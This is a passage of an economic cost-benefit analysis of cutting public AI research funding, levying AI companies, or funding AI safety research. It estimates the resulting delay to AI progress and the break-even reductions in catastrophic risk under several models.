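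Losing $0.3 billion is then a cut of 0.3%. With an elasticity of one half, AI progress slows by 0.15%, so a year's progress takes about half a day longer. If the government repeats the cut every year for five years, the delay adds up to 2.7 days. With $300 billion of research, the cut would be 0.1%, the slowdown 0.05% and the five-year delay 0.9 days.

Five yearly cuts also cost five times as much as one. If a is 20, the total loss is $12.5 billion before discounting, and the break-even risk reduction rises to about 37 in 10 million. Comparing the cost of one cut with the delay from five would understate the policy's cost by a factor of five.

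Dividing the break-even by the length of the delay avoids this mistake. However many times the government repeats the cut, it is worthwhile if each year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.05 percentage points. With $300 billion of research, the break-even is 0.15 points.

A fixed cut also delays AI less as AI research grows. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Much of this spending will serve customers, but research spending will probably grow too. If world AI research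 grows by 50% a year from $100 billion, five cuts delay AI by 1.4 days instead of 2.7. The break-even then rises to about 0.09 points per year of delay if *a* stays at 20.

### Whether the delay could lower the risk enough

McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is 20 times the break-even of 0.05. At that rate, a half-day delay lowers the risk by about 150 in 10 million. If the loss at risk is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, that reduction is worth $51 billion, far more than the $2.5 billion the shift loses elsewhere.

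If a grant dollar delays the largest models only a fifth as much as a company dollar, as guessed earlier, and a is still 20, the break-even rises to 0.25 points per year of delay. McAleese's guess would still be four times as high.

The cut is harder to justify for someone who thinks the risk is small. Superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%. McAleese's guess amounts to removing a fiftieth of the starting risk each year, which here is less than 0.01 percentage points, too little to justify the cut. With Gan's faster learning, an early 12-month pause removes nearly two-thirds of the hazard, which would lower the risk by about 0.24 percentage points. That is enough to justify the cut unless grants have only a fifth of the effect.

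Applying Gan's proportion to such a small risk is questionable, but the model behaves similarly at lower risks. Gan reports that when customers give up the same share of services to fund early safety work, a 10% risk falls to 5.28% and a 5% risk to 2.61%.

By the same arithmetic, small increases in risk are also costly. If a is 5, the shift gains $2.0 billion before counting risk, but a rise in risk of only 0.04 points per year of delay would cancel that gain. In Gan's equations, risk does rise if the extra time produces no safety knowledge.

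Suppose a year of delay either lowers or raises the risk by one point. Even when a is 20, someone who is 53% sure that delay lowers the risk should support the cut, and someone who is 50% sure should oppose it. Better estimates of b and k would do little to settle that disagreement.

### What the assumed value of AI research implies

The value of AI research, a, should be consistent with the delay. Let L be what people would lose if all AI progress arrived a year late, R total AI research spending and ε the elasticity. Cutting research by one dollar delays AI by ε/R years, so

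a = εL / R

If ε is one half and R is $100 billion, a year's delay costs $1 trillion when a is 5 and $4 trillion when a is 20.

Jones and Summers's method relates those sums to economic growth. If AI progress adds 1% to American output each year, a year's delay costs 20% of one year's output at a 5% discount rate, or about $6.2 trillion. That makes *a* about 31. If *a* is 20, AI adds about 0.65% a year, and if *a* is 5, it adds about 0.16%. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy should therefore use a value of *a* well above 20.

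Medical benefits could raise the value of *a* further. At $10 million per life, the $6 billion that AI research loses when *a* is 20 equals 600 lives. The delay is about half a day, so this comes to about 1,100 lives per day of delay, or roughly one in eight of the Americans who die each day. If AI would eventually prevent a larger share of deaths than that, 20 is too low even without counting other benefits. The value of *a* would be lower if the treatments were far off, because later benefits count for less.

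When a is calculated this way, it already includes everything people lose by waiting, so subtracting the value of delayed cures would count that loss twice. But if a comes from studies of business productivity, the analyst still has to add the value of longer lives.

### A levy on AI companies

A government could raise the $1 billion from AI companies instead. Suppose the companies spend $300 billion a year on AI, a third of it on research, and keep their total spending fixed. The levy then takes about $0.33 billion from research and $0.67 billion from customer services and equipment. If each dollar of services and equipment is worth one dollar, the net gain in billions of dollars, leaving risk aside, is

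N = 3.5 − 0.33a − 0.67

The levy gains $1.2 billion if a is 5 and loses $3.8 billion if a is 20. It delays AI by about 0.6 days a year, so when a is 20 it breaks even at 0.07 points per year of delay. This is slightly worse than the first estimate for grants, but much better than the 0.25 points that applies if grants barely affect the largest models. The estimate for the levy needs no such adjustment, because the levy falls directly on the companies that build those models.

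If companies paid the levy with money that would have gone to shareholders, AI research would not shrink. The government would turn $1 billion of shareholders' money into $3.5 billion of value in the other field, a gain of $2.5 billion.

The net gain would not grow in proportion to the levy. The 3% levy described earlier would raise $8.7 billion. If the government quickly put it all into one field, with k at 0.53, the net gain would be only about $0.1 billion when a is 5. Spreading the money across many fields, with k at 0.13, would raise the gain to about $17 billion.

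### Sending the money to safety research

The government could instead move the $1 billion from AI grants to AI safety research. The cut to AI is the same as before, so its cost and the delay are the same too. The safety work itself would have to lower the risk by about 10 in 10 million to match the $3.5 billion of value that astronomy would have produced, assuming it has no other benefits.

In slides from August 2025, Jones assumes that spending a year's American GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. On that assumption, each $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.8 in 10 million, which is far too little to make it a better use of the money than astronomy. The lives saved would be worth about $0.27 billion, less than the $1 billion spent.

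Gilson (2026) reports that Jones wants the country to spend more than $310 billion a year on reducing AI risk, but Jones's baseline doesn't support that amount once the units are corrected.

Shulman and Thornley's programme, which is mostly about pandemics, lowers the risk by 25 in 10 million for each $1 billion spent. At that rate, safety research is worth about $5 billion more than astronomy, though the rate for AI could be quite different.

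Gan's model gives a far larger effect. If total AI research is $100 billion a year and companies divide it between capability and safety as Gan assumes, spending an extra $1 billion a year on safety through the dangerous 18 months would lower a 25% risk by roughly 0.7 percentage points. That is about half a percentage point per $1 billion, or about 60,000 times Jones's rate.

Part of the gap comes from the starting risk, which is 25 times as high in Gan's case. Most of the rest comes from the models' different assumptions about how much difference money makes. Gan's figure is probably too optimistic for public grants, but safety research would still beat astronomy even if that figure were 1,000 times too high. If Jones's rate is right, the government should choose astronomy.

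### Which inputs change the answer

The table changes one input at a time for the original move from AI grants to an unrelated field, and shows where the net result switches between gain and loss. The first four rows exclude risk. With a at 20, b would have to be 8.6 to justify the move, and in practice higher, because a rises with b.

If moving the money has no effect on risk, total AI research spending and the elasticity can't change whether the result is positive or negative. They matter in the last row because they determine how much delay moving the money causes.

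| Input | Starting value | If a is 5, the gain becomes a loss when | If a is 20, the loss becomes a gain when |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, value in the receiving field | 5 | b is below 2.1 | b is above 8.6 |
| k, share lost in the move | 0.3 | k is above 0.7 | never |
| f, share of the cut not replaced | 0.3 | f is above 0.7 | f is below 0.18 |
| a, value of AI research | 5 or 20 | a is above 11.7 | a is below 11.7 |
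| Change in catastrophic risk per year of AI delay | none | risk rises by more than 0.04 points | risk falls by more than 0.05 points |
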